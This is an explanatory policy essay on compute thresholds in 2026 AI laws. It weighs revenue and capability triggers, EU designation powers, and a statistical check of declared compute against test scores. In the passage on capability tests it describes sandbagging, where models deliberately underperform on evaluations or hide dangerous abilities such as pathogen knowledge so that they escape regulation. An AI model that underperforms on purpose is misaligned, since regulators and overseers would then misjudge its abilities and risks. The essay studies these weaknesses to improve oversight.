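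Revenue is hard to game because auditors check it and few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much to sell, and a company might put its model in a subsidiary with few sales. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners in a project as one developer, which would stop the partners from avoiding a rule by dividing the work among several legal entities.

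If a rule covered all of a company's models once one of them crossed the compute threshold, crossing it for the first time would bring a larger regulatory burden. Mid-sized companies, which already have the strongest reason to shrink a training run to stay below the threshold, would have even more reason to do so.

### Designation by capability

Regulating capability directly addresses more kinds of avoidance than any other remedy. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can do this by designating models below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, lets it act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can use this power even if a model became capable through distillation or better data, or if its developer misreported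 the compute used.

*Annex XIII* of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, lists the number of parameters, the amount of training data and compute among the criteria for designation. The European Commission also lists capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools.

A rule that relies on capability tests can also be gamed, because developers can lower their models' scores. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one it releases. Meta entered a customized version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard to get a higher score, and a company avoiding regulation could submit a customized version to get a lower one. EU rules give developers above the compute threshold a reason to want poor results, since they can contest the presumption with evidence that their model is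 weaker than the most advanced ones.

Commercial pressure limits this, because a company cannot easily tell customers that its model beats every rival while telling the AI Office that it is mediocre, and officials can compare the two sets of scores. The comparison is less useful for dangerous abilities because no company advertises them. A developer could suppress knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, for example, during testing at little commercial cost.

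Even in an honest test, a model may fail a task because the evaluator prompted it poorly, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Erben and colleagues propose combining many benchmarks into one measure, which would reduce the benefit of gaming any one of them.

Developers still have much influence over what the tests mean. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office relies on definitions, including that of "frontier," that companies partly set. Companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that officials could see which ones a company made. The list would not force companies to choose well, but it would make convenient choices easier to notice.

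The European Commission has also put off some of the necessary work. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document gave low priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria, but a developer just below 10^25 FLOP has little guidance on when it would do so.

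### Checking declared compute against test scores

Erben and colleagues propose another check that requires no access to a developer's records. Because capability has tended to rise with compute, a regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. If the model performs unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator investigates. Unlike the other remedies, this check directly addresses false reports.

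How well this check works depends on how accurately the regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its scores. Suppose the estimates for honestly declared models are typically off by a factor of 3. This is a fairly generous assumption, since the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same company would imply a factor of about 4. If the regulator investigates whenever its estimate is more than nine times the declared figure, it will investigate about 2% of honestly declared models by chance. If the typical error is a factor of 5, the regulator must raise the cutoff to 25 times the declared figure to keep that rate.

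| True compute of a model declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Chance of investigation, typical error of 3× | Chance of investigation, typical error of 5× |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 (honest) | 2% | 2% |
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 9% | 6% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 23% | 13% |
| 9 × 10^25 | 54% | 28% |

The check would usually miss a developer that halved its reported compute to get under the EU's threshold, and would catch about half of those that reported a tenth of their actual compute. It could still help the regulator decide which models to investigate. If 5 of 100 models were declared at a quarter of their actual compute, and the check's typical error was a factor of 3, the regulator would investigate about three models, one of which would have been under-reported.

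Its weakness is that it checks reported compute against the relation between compute and capability, which people estimate from those same reports. An honest developer that used distillation to get four times as much from its compute has the same scores as one that used four times the compute it reported, so both have a 23% chance of being investigated.

The old curve becomes misleading as better methods spread. If all developers became six times as efficient in a year and the regulator didn't update its curve, it would investigate about 36% of honest models. In the group of 100, it would open about 38 investigations to find four false reports.

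Refitting the curve every few months would correct for the average gain. But new methods don't reach every developer at once, so the typical error could grow from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5, and the chance of catching a fourfold understatement would fall from 23% to 13%. The regulator would also have to rely on the compute figures that developers declared. If they all reported half their true compute, the curve would shift by the same factor and no model would stand out.

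The check makes more sense for finding models to designate. A model that performs far above expectations has either used more compute than its developer declared or become capable in some other way, and the European Commission has reason to examine it in both cases. The Commission would learn little about who had lied, but it would find the models that a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

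Better evidence of false reporting has to come from sources other than the developer's own figures. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, so the EU would need help from other governments. Employees are another source, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Neither source depends on the scaling relation, so efficiency gains do not weaken them.

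### What the laws of 2026 use

Most measures aimed at advanced models still begin with compute, and lawmakers have mainly added other tests to it.

| Measure | Compute | Capability | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | The legal standard, and a basis for designation | Designation can also consider users and tools |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | No | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
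| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Above 10^26 | No | Follows California's definitions |
| Arizona HB 4098 (proposed) | Above 10^26 | No | Training cost; distillation from a covered model |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology | Prohibits some deals above 10^25; requires notice of others above 10^23 | No | Lower limit of 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

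The Treasury rule, which took effect in January 2025, is unusual because it applies to American investors but depends on the training compute of the Chinese company they want to invest in. A company seeking American money therefore has a reason to keep its models small or to claim that they are.

Other American states have avoided the question by regulating how people use AI. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Colorado law about systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or health care. A developer cannot avoid such a law by changing a training run, but the law doesn't cover a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

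### A first filter, or no filter

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue against compute thresholds. They say such a rule will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and will miss more as designs become more efficient. They also worry that it will steer developers away from compute-heavy designs for reasons unrelated to safety. In their most serious scenario, developers stop training at the threshold and release models that make more mistakes and do more harm than fully trained ones would.

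That last effect is probably small. Cutting a run only slightly over the threshold barely affects the model, and a developer planning a much larger run would usually lose more from the cut than it gained by avoiding the legal duties. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to design efficient models, regardless of the law. The models that thresholds miss are a better argument for dropping thresholds, because their number should grow as developers find more ways to improve a model without adding to its counted compute.

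The case for keeping a threshold depends on what happens after a model crosses it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold to select models for further scrutiny. If crossing it leads to an evaluation, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money, but the results can end the scrutiny. Without a threshold, a regulator would have to test every model or choose which to test by some other rule, and developers would respond to that rule too. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that companies need a clear line, since a legal test with several vague parts would leave them unsure whether the law applied.

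This argument is stronger in the EU than in California or New York, because only EU officials can designate a strong model that falls below the threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on that power in their reply to Sara Hooker's criticism that small models often outperform large ones. Anthropic still endorsed California's SB 53, calling 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" while warning that the law might not cover some powerful models.

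Each year, regulators could test models on both sides of the threshold to check whether it still catches the most capable ones. If 18 of the 20 strongest were above it, regulators could cover the other two by designation. If half were below, they would have to find so many models by other means that the threshold would save them little work.
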